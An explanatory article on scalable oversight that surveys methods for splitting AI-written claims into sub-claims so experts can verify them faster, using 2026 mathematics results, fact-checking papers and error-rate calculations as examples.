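# Splitting AI outputs into checkable sub-claims to save expert time

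## Why expert checking is scarce, and what splitting a claim is meant to do

Large language models now write proofs, research reports and technical analyses faster than specialists can read them, but someone still has to decide whether to accept their claims. One way to reduce the expert time this takes is to have other models split the main claim into smaller statements, or sub-claims, that a person or a program can check one at a time. Experts then handle only the sub-claims that need human judgment. This approach is part of scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI work that is too long, too plentiful or too hard for people to check unaided.

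### The backlog in mathematics

The shortage is clearest in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, in 372 families of related results. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, whereas experts typically need months or even years to review a major result. Even if a specialist could settle each family in one working week, which is almost certainly too optimistic, the 372 families would take about eight years of full-time work, and no one person knows enough number theory, operator algebra and complexity theory to check them all.

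Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reported that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke the reasoning in one of them, and the other two were affected as well. OpenAI said an internal audit had turned up the problems, and it made revisions to 14 more manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI had published about 50 per cent of the results without full verification. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had been formalized, meaning translated into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The two percentages measure different things, since a person may still have carefully read a result that has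 no Lean version.

Experts who tried to read the papers found them difficult. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes how a senior colleague of the writer tried to read a manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. In a post collected by Planet Musings (2026), the physicist Matt Strassler wrote that the world does not have enough human experts to verify and condense all the papers, and he expects the monthly volume to grow. Papers also come from outside the laboratories. In the same collection, an anonymous early-career mathematician describes solving so many open problems with GPT Pro that writing ten papers that semester would be feasible, and dreads having to referee a proportionate number of other people's.

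Nature described human referees as already stretched thin by papers that humans had written. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recalls Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, which ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations. Referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years and could not certify all of it. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, thinks that AI has made ideas almost effortless to generate and moved the bottleneck to verifying them.

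Lean reduces the need for a human to check a proof, to some extent. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had full confidence in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Nobody will read those 17 million lines, but a mathematician can read the short formal statement at the top to see whether it really is the Riemann Hypothesis.

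That remaining human task matters more than it may seem. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a written paper with accompanying Lean code. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the code does not correspond to the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore probably did little damage, but anyone who thought Lean had verified the paper was mistaken. Outside mathematics, there is usually no equivalent of Lean. For example, there is no formal language in which a program could check a market forecast or a safety assessment.

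### Work nobody could judge, and work nobody has time to judge

Researchers pursue scalable oversight with two aims, which they do not always distinguish. The first is to judge work that no human could judge, even with unlimited time. Anthropic's paper *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) leans toward this aim, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The second is to judge work that an expert could judge well given a month to spend on it.

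Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that the shortage of time is the more central case. A developer who must oversee a great many AI actions can spend only a small fraction of the project's budget on each, and that limit determines how subtle a flaw must be to escape notice. Shlegeris has in mind early dangerous models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that reviewers with the whole project's budget would fail to evaluate one of these models' actions correctly, but very plausible that reviewers would fail in the time they actually get. On this view, a good oversight method produces the same quality of judgment in fewer human hours, or better judgment in the same hours.

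He concedes that the distinction between "too expensive" and "impossible" fades at the extreme, where an action is so subtle that reviewing it would cost more than the entire project. The Riemann proof is close to that extreme. At five seconds a line, one reader would need nearly twelve working years to read its 17 million lines, which could be called either too expensive or impossible. Most professional documents are far from this extreme.

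A commenter on Shlegeris's post gives the example of a reviewer who must rate an AI system's bug fix and make sure that it adds no security hole. The reviewer has to understand the relevant parts of the program, the new tests and the purpose of the change. She needs to know how good this fix is, which requires less than knowing the best possible one. The commenter thinks that understanding an action at this level requires breaking it into steps with specific purposes, possibly steps that an AI system proposed.

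Splitting also suits a shortage of expert time because an expert who is able to judge the complete output can occasionally do a whole check (a review of the complete output, without splitting) and compare her verdict with the one from splitting. If no human could judge the complete output, this test isn't possible, and a wrong decomposition may never be noticed.

### Who does what

Four roles recur in these methods. A model produces an output containing a claim that someone must accept or reject. A decomposer, also a model, splits the claim into sub-claims. A machine checker, which may be another language model or a strict program such as Lean, judges sub-claims before any person sees them. The expert judges the remaining sub-claims. One model can fill several of these roles, which is convenient but risky because it may make the same mistake in more than one role.

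To illustrate the whole procedure, suppose an AI system has written an eighty-page report for a company that concludes that moving the warehouse will save 1.5 million euros a year.

1. Someone writes the claim down as a single statement, with its figure and its period, so that everyone is checking the same thing.
2. Several decomposers, forming an ensemble, split the claim independently. One of them lists these sub-claims: the old site costs 5.0 million a year, the new one will cost 3.2 million, extra haulage will cost 0.3 million, and no other cost will change.
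3. A program or a person compares the lists. Another decomposer has included a sub-claim about wages, because the new site is in a dearer town. The comparison also serves to test sufficiency, the property that the claim must be true if all the listed sub-claims are true. Without the last item on the first list, the sums come out right and the claim could still be false.
4. Machine checkers take the routine sub-claims. They compare both site costs with the leases and the bills, and redo the subtraction.
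5. The expert gets the haulage estimate and the question about wages, each with the passages of the report that bear on it. She does not get the other seventy-odd pages.
6. A combination rule turns the verdicts into a verdict on the claim. The simplest rule accepts the claim only if every sub-claim has passed and the list is sufficient.

Any expert time saved comes from the pages the expert did not read, where errors can go unnoticed. Suppose the firm stores frozen food and the new building has no cold room. If every decomposer overlooks this for the same reason, their lists will agree, the wages will turn out fine, and the claim will pass. Lean's developers guard against a similar failure by keeping versions of its core checker in several programming languages, where the same bug is unlikely to appear twice. Language models trained on much the same text give less protection of this kind.

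Studies can also easily measure the wrong saving. They may report how often a machine checker is right, how many reviews experts did, or how many minutes experts spent, and none of these figures can substitute for another. An expert who receives ten sub-claims instead of one report has more items to check. She may finish sooner, or she may take longer if she has to reopen the report each time to find out what a sub-claim means.

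### Passing what is wrong, discarding what is right

Any checking procedure can make two kinds of error. Suppose a buyer asks a mechanic to inspect a used car. If the mechanic checks the brakes, tyres and engine but misses a cracked frame, and the buyer takes the car, that is a false acceptance. If a loose wire sets off a warning light and the buyer turns down a sound car, that is a false rejection. The buyer could avoid all false rejections by buying every car, or all false acceptances by buying none, so a low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

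Splitting a claim affects both. The cracked frame got through because nobody had put the frame on the list, and a list of sub-claims with a gap fails in the same way, however carefully people check the listed items. A longer list closes gaps, but if one failed item is enough to reject the whole claim, each added item is also another chance for a problem like the loose wire.

False acceptance is harder to avoid by instinct when an AI wrote the work. Tao pointed out in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that bad mathematical writing used to reveal a bad mathematician, and that AI has broken this signal. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems, says that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

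False rejection gets less attention, perhaps because nobody hears about the correct results that were discarded. When a writer for Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile October results, the model dismissed it as a serious hallucination. The model may have caught an error or rejected a correct result. It takes an expert to tell which, and the field is short of experts.

### Where the idea came from

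Decomposition entered AI safety as a way to train systems, before anyone needed it to clear a backlog. In 2018 Paul Christiano and colleagues published iterated amplification, a proposal for building a capable AI system from many small pieces of work. Ought, a research organisation that took up the idea, explains it on its *Factored Cognition* project page with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes at a computer to answer questions, and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also experiences 15 minutes but, from the person's point of view, replies at once, so the person can answer much more than they could alone. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, then 10,101 people, counting the original, do about 2,500 hours of thinking in 15 minutes of the original person's time.

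In Christiano's approach, decomposition was meant to provide training data. A developer cannot easily record a person thinking about a hard question for a year, but can record many people doing small, explicit tasks, train a model to imitate them, and apply the model repeatedly. This assumes that sophisticated reasoning can be broken into small, mostly independent tasks, which Ought called factored cognition. Ought set out to learn whether people who never see the whole problem can solve difficult problems this way. It built software for splitting questions recursively and ran a collaborative exercise on programming puzzles.

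In October 2019, Ought (2019) announced that it had switched from factored generation, which breaks up the task of producing an answer, to factored evaluation, which breaks up the task of judging answers that experts have already given. In the new set-up, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album, but she could read no more than 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read all of it, one honest and the other trying to mislead her. She could ask up to six questions, and a new judge under the same limits settled each disputed reply. The experts could not lie about quotations from the text, so the judges could rely on those quotations. An experiment of this type, on film reviews, followed in 2020.

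It is easier to split up the evaluation of a piece of work than its production. Workers who produce a proof in fragments must between them come up with every idea it needs. When they judge a finished proof, the author has already supplied the ideas, and they only need to find where it breaks, if it does. Checking AI outputs by sub-claims follows this later version of Ought's project, but for a very different purpose. Ought kept its judges from reading the whole text because it wanted to imitate a future in which nobody could. An expert checking one of OpenAI's manuscripts can read every page, but wants to know which pages she can skip.

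The people in Ought's experiments did the splitting themselves, but Ought was already trying to automate this with a system built on the language model GPT-2. The system broke a question into subquestions, looked each one up on Google and combined the replies. It was an early decomposer, although it split questions to answer them rather than to check someone else's answer.

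## Writing sub-claims an expert can check

Many current decomposers follow FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues published in 2023 to measure how much of a model-written biography is true. A model breaks the biography into short statements, a checker compares each statement with Wikipedia, and the score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. This produces a list of what the text says, but an expert deciding whether to accept a claim needs a list of what the claim depends on, and the text may leave some of that out. The warehouse report, for instance, could give both site costs without mentioning its assumption that no other cost will change.

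### Sufficient lists and missing premises

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, describe a way to estimate whether an AI agent has completed its task. They want the sub-claims to be "individually necessary and jointly sufficient", which in symbols is

G ≡ G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₘ

where ∧ means "and". The claim G is true exactly when every sub-claim is true. If the agent's job was to fix a bug, the list might read "the reported bug has gone" and "the agent introduced no new defects". Without the second item, an agent that fixed the bug and broke something else would pass. That is a missing premise, and it leads to false acceptance.

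An unnecessary item can cause a false rejection instead. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, gave GPT-4o the FActScore prompt and a claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches. One of the resulting sub-claims was that Ronaldo has a team. In an example from *FIZZ* (2024), a model split a sentence about a mass rising from the sea and included the item "The mass is a noun". A source about the mass is unlikely to confirm that, so a strict checker could mark the item unsupported and reject a true sentence. *FIZZ* filters out items that do not follow from the original text.

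A list can also look complete but support its claim only weakly. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) includes an argument that the Chinese city of Ordos must be in the west because it is rural and China's rural areas are often in the west. The argument scored 2 out of 5 for sufficiency, where 4 or more counts as sufficient, because what is often true of rural areas may be false of one of them. Annotators of earlier datasets only had to say whether the reasoning went wrong, and they accepted most arguments, including many redundant, irrelevant and fallacious ones. So it is probably better to ask a reviewer how strongly a list supports the claim than whether the list looks reasonable.

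The usual instructions to decomposers make missing premises more likely. The splitting prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025) tells the model to extract only what the paragraph explicitly states, including statements that are wrong. This makes sense for grading a text, since a decomposer that silently corrected errors would hide them. But a decomposer that follows the prompt can't supply a premise that the report omitted. Anyone who wants a sufficient list of sub-claims has to ask for the unstated premises too, preferably marked as additions so that the expert doesn't look for them in the report.

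### One fact per item, in words that stand alone

*CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example of an error that can occur when one item contains several facts. The claim was that the gene variant APOE4 increases the production of one protein in nerve cells, increases a chemical change in another protein, and causes a type of nerve cell to degenerate. The evidence supported the first two parts and contradicted the last. A machine checker accepted the claim when it judged all three parts together, but caught the false part when it judged them separately. A person might do better than the checker, but could still give only one verdict on all three parts if they were in a single item.

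A single fact is hard to define exactly. Gunjal and Durrett's *Molecular Facts* (2024) points out that researchers who split texts into "atomic facts" rarely define the term rigorously. The statement that an athlete was a medallist at the European Championships in 1986 could be one fact or three (the medal, the venue and the date). Depending on the splitting method, the same kind of biography yields an average of 20.2 to 32.9 items.

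Each sub-claim also has to make sense on its own. An expert can't check "It rose by 12 per cent after the change" without knowing what rose and what changed. Replacing pronouns with names, as the *FactReasoner* prompt requires, helps but isn't always enough. "The new warehouse will cost 3.2 million" still needs a currency, a time period and a statement of what the figure includes.

The decomposer in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) stops if the surrounding sentences don't settle what a phrase refers to, and returns a fixed message to indicate this. This is better than guessing, which could lead the expert to check a statement the report never made. The paper's full requirements are that each sub-claim should have the level of detail the checker expects, be checkable against evidence, follow from the original sentence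 and make sense on its own, and that the sub-claims together should cover every checkable fact in the sentence. Sub-claims that cover the whole sentence can still be insufficient for the claim, because the claim may need something the sentence doesn't say.

A good current model doesn't often break these rules on short passages. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks AI answers to veterinary questions against the excerpts they cite. They examined how Gemini 3 Flash had split 120 passages, most about a sentence long, and found problems in 11. Five had wording that drifted slightly from the original meaning, three were incompletely split, two had an item that still referred to something outside itself, and one produced uninformative items. They found no invented facts or omissions. Correcting the 11 lists by hand changed those passages' scores by an average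 of 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale.

This is encouraging, but splitting a sentence into about four items is much easier than splitting an eighty-page report. Even at the same error rate, if a claim depended on ten such passages and the flaws occurred independently, the chance of at least one flawed list would be about 62 per cent, although most of the flaws would be minor. "No omissions" means only that the model covered everything in the passage. Kartáč and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not look for things the answer itself left out, so the audit provides no evidence about missing premises.

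### Evidence beside each item

An expert can judge a sub-claim faster if the relevant passages come with it. In King and colleagues' scheme, a model attaches evidence to each sub-claim, cites the steps of the agent's record that the evidence comes from, and labels it as supporting the sub-claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. Suppose an agent repaired a function, ran it and got the expected output, but gave up on the project's full test suite when some software would not install. The model would label the output as supporting the sub-claim that the bug is fixed, and the abandoned test run as unverified. The unverified label matters because agents often fail by stopping before they have confirmed that an action worked. The obvious risk is that the model cites the wrong passages and the expert approves a sub-claim after reading a page that doesn't settle it.

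In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matching matters. They split 399 complex rumours, posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, into 1,169 sub-claims. Three doctoral students labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and highlighted the sentences in news articles that justified the label. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged the original claims under several conditions. The researchers scored it by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights performance on true and false claims equally.

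The model scored 0.564 when given the whole claim and all its evidence. It scored 0.587 when given the sub-claims, the students' labels and all the evidence repeated after each sub-claim, but this difference could be due to chance. The score rose to 0.627 when each sub-claim came with its own matched evidence instead. Two other datasets had no matched evidence, and the model got no labels for them. Splitting the claims and repeating the evidence made no clear difference on one of these, COVID-Fact, and lowered the score by 0.067 on the other, MMM-Fact.

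The gain of 0.063 depended on giving the model the students' labels for whether each part was true. Without the labels, the score with matched evidence was 0.549, slightly worse than without splitting. When Qwen3-14B predicted the labels itself, the score was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence, so matching seems to limit the harm from wrong labels.

Correct labels are less artificial than they sound, because an expert would supply them for the items she reads. But people also picked the evidence by hand, and finding the relevant passages is a large part of the work that splitting should save the expert. The experiment measured only the accuracy of a model's final verdicts. Akhter and colleagues leave to future work whether sub-claims help human fact-checkers or just give them more to think about.

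### Combining the verdicts

Requiring every sub-claim to pass is only one way to combine the results. Suppose a machine checker gives three sub-claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 of being true, and the whole claim passes if the combined figure is at least 0.5.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold (each at least 0.5) | one item fails | reject |
| Weakest item | 0.30 | reject |
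| Product | 0.24 | reject |
| Harmonic mean | 0.54 | accept |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | accept |
| Ordinary average | 0.70 | accept |

The outcome here depends only on the rule for combining the results. FActScore measures how reliable a text is overall, so averaging is reasonable there, but it works poorly for a claim that depends on every item. If 99 steps of a proof are right and one is wrong, the average is 99 per cent but the proof fails. Fact-checking systems often require all items to hold, but Magomere and colleagues apply that rule only to sentences and short passages, and use the harmonic mean for complete responses.

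An average can also give more weight to the items that matter most. Kartáč and colleagues use a model to grade the harm each statement could do if it were wrong, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). They raise the grade to the power 2.426 to get the statement's weight, so a grade of 5 counts about fifty times as much as a grade of 1. If an answer contains nine grade 1 statements that its sources support and one unsupported drug dosage with grade 5, the ordinary average is 90 per cent and the weighted average is about 15 per cent.

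How much such weights improve agreement with experts depends on what the score measures. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the checker, they raised the correlation with veterinary experts' scores from 0.67 to 0.74 when the score was the total amount of unverified harm, but lowered it slightly, from 0.77 to 0.76, when the score was the share of each passage that was supported.

Multiplying the items' probabilities is correct if the claim requires every item to be true and the items are independent given the evidence. The product falls quickly as the list grows, and twenty items at 0.95 each give 0.36. If all twenty rest on the same contract, they are probably all true or all false together, and the true figure could be as high as 0.95. It can't be higher, because a claim that requires every item is never more probable than its least probable item. The weakest-item rule, which uses that item's probability,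 therefore gives the highest probability consistent with the individual ones.

King and colleagues compared the product with means, the maximum and these limits. Among the rules that need no training, the product gave the probabilities that best matched how often agents succeeded. In a separate test of ways to use the sub-claims, telling a model to reason through them and then state one overall confidence gave an average gap of 0.38 between confidence and success rate. Building the list explicitly first reduced the gap only to 0.35, while scoring each item separately and multiplying the scores reduced it to 0.10.

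The product was worse at ranking successes above failures. It scored 0.68 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.73 for the model that only reasoned through the sub-claims. Someone deciding which outputs to send to an expert first may care more about the ranking than the exact probabilities.

Some claims can be written as a formula. For example, the warehouse saving is the old site's cost minus both the new site's cost and the extra haulage, so an error of 0.1 million in the haulage estimate changes the saving by 0.1 million. The expert can use the formula to work out how precise she has to be, which she couldn't do from a list of ticks.

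### The step from the list to the claim

All of these rules assume that the list is sufficient. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test in which this is deliberately false. They took 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes, split each into events, shuffled the events and had a model write them up as a smooth new story. Every event still happened in the original, but the new story implies different causes. In their example, Mike was violent towards Amy, she left him, and later she went out with John. The reordered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

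FActScore could not distinguish the true summaries from the false ones, scoring 50.45 where chance is 50. GPT-4o mini, the model FActScore was using, scored 64.23 when it read the whole text, which is still poor. Zheng and colleagues then added a check on the order of events and improved on existing splitting methods by more than 8 per cent. That closes one gap, but someone first had to know that the lists left out the order of events.

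A more general check is to give the list to a person or model who did not write it and ask them to describe how the claim could be false even if every item is true. If they find a way, the list needs another item. If they don't, that is some evidence that the list is sufficient, though they may have missed the same thing as whoever wrote it.

This step is easy to skip. Suppose an AI report tells a company that a $1.2 million battery will pay for itself in under four years. Decomposer A lists three sub-claims: the battery costs $1.2 million, it will save $350,000 a year, and dividing the price by the savings gives about 3.4 years. A machine checker finds the price in the supplier's quotation and redoes the division. An energy specialist reviews the savings estimate and agrees with it. All three sub-claims check out, and the claim would pass every rule in the table above, even though nobody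 has checked that the three sub-claims are enough to establish it.

### Prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning

The easiest way to get a decomposer is to write instructions for an existing model. Magomere and colleagues use a four-step prompt. The model finds the part of a sentence that evidence could confirm or refute, rewrites it to stand alone, identifies relations such as cause, time or comparison, and then splits it while keeping those relations. They tested the prompt on Llama models, which Meta publishes for anyone to run, by passing the sub-claims to a machine checker called MiniCheck and scoring its verdicts. Over six test settings, the average macro-F1 (out of 100) was 69.17 with an 8-billion-parameter decomposer, 71.30 with 70 billion and 71.07 with 405 billion. Using a model fifty times larger raised the score by only about two points, so size alone makes little difference,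 at least with this checker.

Another way is to train a small model to reproduce lists of sub-claims that a larger one has written. Magomere and colleagues had the 405-billion-parameter Llama split about 15,700 sentences, discarded the badly formatted results and trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 13,700 of the rest. The small model needs less compute to run, but it may pick up the larger model's tendencies. Magomere and colleagues list reliance on a single teacher model as a limitation. This matters more for an ensemble, because several decomposers trained on the same model's output are likely to leave out the same things.

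Reinforcement learning doesn't need a reference answer. The decomposer writes several lists of sub-claims for the same sentence, a reward formula scores each list, and training makes lists like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The hard part is writing the formula. Magomere and colleagues use the sum of three rewards, each between 0 and 1.

- The format reward checks that the output contains its reasoning and a readable list in the right places.
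- The checker reward is 1 − (p̄ − ℓ)². Here p̄ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that MiniCheck gives the sub-claims, and ℓ is 1 if the sentence is really true and 0 if it is false.
- For the checklist reward, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judges whether each sub-claim holds one checkable statement, is relevant, keeps the necessary qualifiers, names what it refers to and adds nothing.

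Suppose the decomposer splits a false sentence into items with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The geometric mean is 0.62 and the checker reward is 0.61. If another split isolates the error more clearly and the last item gets 0.05, the mean falls to 0.34 and the reward rises to 0.88. The decomposer therefore learns to write items that MiniCheck classifies correctly and with confidence.

The decomposer trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning scored 71.75 on average, compared with 65.51 for the FActScore prompt on the same small model. It produced 8.14 items per input, compared with 22.92 for FActScore. A comparison of training methods on two of the test sets shows some variation behind the average score. One test set contains biography sentences, similar to the reinforcement learning data, and the other (FELM) contains answers to world-knowledge questions.

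| Training | Biographies: macro-F1 | Items | FELM: macro-F1 | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 67.46 | 2.00 | 68.57 | 5.05 |
| Imitation only | 71.55 | 2.28 | 66.39 | 5.01 |
| Reinforcement, format and checker rewards | 72.71 | 1.49 | 64.94 | 3.40 |
| Imitation, then all three rewards | 73.15 | 2.36 | 67.23 | 5.22 |

The untrained decomposer did best on FELM. Training on the checker's accuracy without the checklist made the lists of sub-claims coarser, which worked well for MiniCheck on biographies but made results worse on unfamiliar material. Adding imitation and the checklist to the training partly reversed that decline. A team that wants to check market forecasts or safety assessments should probably try a good prompt before training a decomposer, because published training data mostly covers other kinds of claims.

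*DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) ties the reward more closely to what a good list requires. Its decomposer, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, asks a series of questions about a claim, answers each from a given document and then gives a verdict. It was trained on 5,464 claims, using the sum of seven rewards.

1. Format: the questions, answers and verdict appear in the required structure.
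2. Verification: the final verdict is right.
3. Question count: the number of questions is close to the number in a reference list by GPT-5 mini.
4. Diversity: the questions don't repeat each other.
5. Coverage: a judge model that sees only the claim and the answers, without the document, can recover the right verdict.
6. Necessity: the judge repeats this with each answer removed in turn, to find out which answers matter.
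7. Joint quality: each question is answerable from the document and about a single point, and its answer is faithful to the document. The three scores multiply, so failing one of them entirely can't be offset by the others.

Coverage tests sufficiency, and a computer can run the test thousands of times. Necessity was harder to measure. When the researchers asked the judge how relevant each question was, nearly every question got about 0.9, including those that led to the wrong verdict. They instead adopted a score based on whether the judge reaches the right verdict with and without the question's answer. A question scores 1 if the judge is right only with the answer, one half if the judge is right either way, 0 if the judge is wrong either way, and −1 if the judge is right only without it. The list gets the score of its worst question, so useful questions cannot offset a misleading one.

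On nine test sets of the same kinds as the training data, the trained model averaged 86.3 per cent balanced accuracy, which is the mean of its accuracy on true and on false claims. The original Qwen model scored 83.7 when given the whole claim and document. Eight other splitting methods built on the same Qwen model all scored lower than that, so splitting does not always help. On two test sets of unfamiliar kinds, the trained model scored 69.8, against 68.5 for the original model with step-by-step reasoning.

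Removing the necessity reward lowered scores by only 0.1 points on the familiar sets but by 4.8 on the unfamiliar ones. Removing the coverage reward lowered them by 0.1 and 3.9 points, respectively. These figures are rough because there were only two unfamiliar sets, but they suggest that rewards for a well-made list matter most when the claims are new.

The coverage reward can still miss an omission, as in the battery example. The judge's verdict counts as right if it matches a label that somebody has already assigned based on a given document, so if the document never mentions a cost, a list that also ignores it can earn full marks. Roy Dipta and colleagues also trained a version with labels for only 10 per cent of the claims, and it did almost as well (84.6 and 69.7). For the unlabelled claims, the coverage reward goes to attempts that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts,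 so it rewards any error that most of them share.

### Lists for a machine and lists for a person

All the scores above for trained decomposers measure whether a machine reached the right verdict, and a list of sub-claims that suits one machine may not suit another. When Magomere and colleagues replaced MiniCheck with a different checker, their decomposer's macro-F1 on short passages by ChatGPT fell from 78.55 to 63.30. Some of that drop may be because the second checker is weaker, and the trained decomposer still beat the untrained one on most datasets. But an expert differs from MiniCheck far more than the second checker does. Checking that 12 February 2025 is a date takes a program almost no computation, while an expert who meets several such items may start to skim.

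The checklist reward comes closer to what a person needs, since it favours clear wording and complete qualifiers, but a language model does the judging. Three of the researchers also graded lists for 429 sentences by hand, without knowing which method had written each list, and their trained decomposer did well on clarity, completeness and lack of repetition. This shows that the lists are well made, but not that they help an expert reach a better or faster verdict.

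*Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, a research plan, is more explicit about who should be able to check the pieces. It proposes rewarding a decomposer for the correctness of the final result while keeping each piece within a weaker model's abilities, so that a person or a model of about human ability can judge each piece reliably. The plan leaves open the sufficiency problem, which is whether the whole must be correct if every piece is.

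Rewarding a decomposer for its usefulness to people would require giving its lists to experts and scoring it on whether their verdicts were right and quick. With reinforcement learning, this would take a lot of expert time. Magomere and colleagues used about 2,300 training examples, so an expert who spent five minutes on a single list for each would need more than 190 hours, and the method requires several lists per example. Researchers who have trained decomposers to help programmers check code still used machines in place of people for most of the training signal.

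## How finely to split, and when one complete check is better

Suppose a true claim has 20 sub-claims, and a checker judges each one correctly 98 per cent of the time. If one failed sub-claim is enough to reject the whole claim, the claim passes with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, so the procedure rejects about one true claim in three. The pass rate would be 90 per cent with five sub-claims and 36 per cent with 50.

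This assumes that mistakes on different items are independent. If they aren't, the pass rate for 20 items could be anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent.

The long list does catch false claims well. If one of the 20 items is false, the claim passes only if the checker misses that item, which happens at most 2 per cent of the time. By comparison, an expert who reads the complete output and is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false, accepts 10 per cent of false claims and rejects 10 per cent of true ones. The list is better if accepting a false claim would be disastrous, but worse if good results are rare and valuable. This comparison assumes that the list is sufficient.

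One improvement that takes little extra work is to have a second person recheck each failed item, and to reject the claim only if an item fails twice. If the two people's mistakes are independent, about 99 per cent of true claims now pass, but the chance of missing a false item rises from 2 to 4 per cent.

This second look may matter even more when the checker is a machine. In the rumour experiment by Akhter and colleagues, only about 28 per cent of the sub-claims that Qwen3-14B labelled false were actually false. Only about 9 per cent of all sub-claims in that data were false, which makes false alarms likely, but rejecting a claim on one such verdict would still discard many true claims. A more cautious checker, which labelled 35 per cent of sub-claims "unverified", raised fewer false alarms but caught only 4 per cent of the false sub-claims.

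### How many checks are enough

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate how many checks keep both kinds of error within chosen limits. They borrow from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In their setup, the prover is a language model defending one fixed claim, and the verifier is a person with limited time.

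The running example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. Before asking the model anything, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule has to meet, for example, that a speaker called Lee is never scheduled for two sessions at once. She then picks requirements at random, has the model point to the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If a check fails, she rejects the claim.

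The calculation has five steps.

1. Find q, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly. If the schedule breaks one requirement out of 100, a random draw misses it 99 times in 100, so q is 0.99.
2. Find c, the lowest chance that the reviewer carries out a check correctly.
3. Combine them. In the worst case every botched check passes, so a false claim passes a single check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q).
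4. Multiply that figure over all the checks. The product is an upper bound on false acceptance.
5. Multiply c over all the checks, together with a, the lowest chance that an honest model supplies adequate evidence when asked. This product is a lower bound on the chance that a true claim passes.

Both products shrink as the review gets longer. The limit on false acceptance therefore sets the shortest acceptable review, and the limit on false rejection sets the longest. The checks don't have to be independent, but q, c and a must hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

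Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a q of 0.2, a model that always supplies adequate evidence, and a reviewer who starts at 98.5 per cent reliability and loses 0.1 points with each check as she tires. They allow 10 per cent false acceptance and 20 per cent false rejection. Any length from 2 to 11 checks meets both targets, as the formulas show:

| Checks | False claims pass at most | True claims pass at least | Meets both targets |
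|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 98.5% | no |
| 2 | 4.5% | 96.9% | yes |
| 5 | 0.04% | 91.8% | yes |
| 11 | under 0.00001% | 80.1% | yes |
| 12 | under 0.000002% | 78.0% | no |

Going from 2 checks to 11 lowers true acceptance by nearly 17 points and adds protection that almost nobody needs. One version of the method avoids this by keeping a running score. The score starts at 1, and the reviewer divides it by the figure from step 3 after each passed check. She accepts the output once the score reaches 10, which is 1 divided by the false-acceptance limit. The first pass brings the score to 4.7 and the second to 22, so she stops after two.

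The table also assumes that each check gets the same attention however many there are, but a reviewer with one afternoon has to divide that time among them. When Zhang and colleagues split a fixed amount of effort equally, the acceptable number of checks was 2 to 4 for the smallest amount they tried and 2 to 10 for an amount nine times as large. Extra effort raised the maximum but never changed the minimum.

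### Five random checks against one complete check

The same framework can compare a review in small steps with one complete check. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model has multiplied two 20-by-20 matrices (square grids of numbers), and the reviewer must decide whether the answer is right. She does a complete check by multiplying the matrices herself with a calculating tool and comparing every entry.

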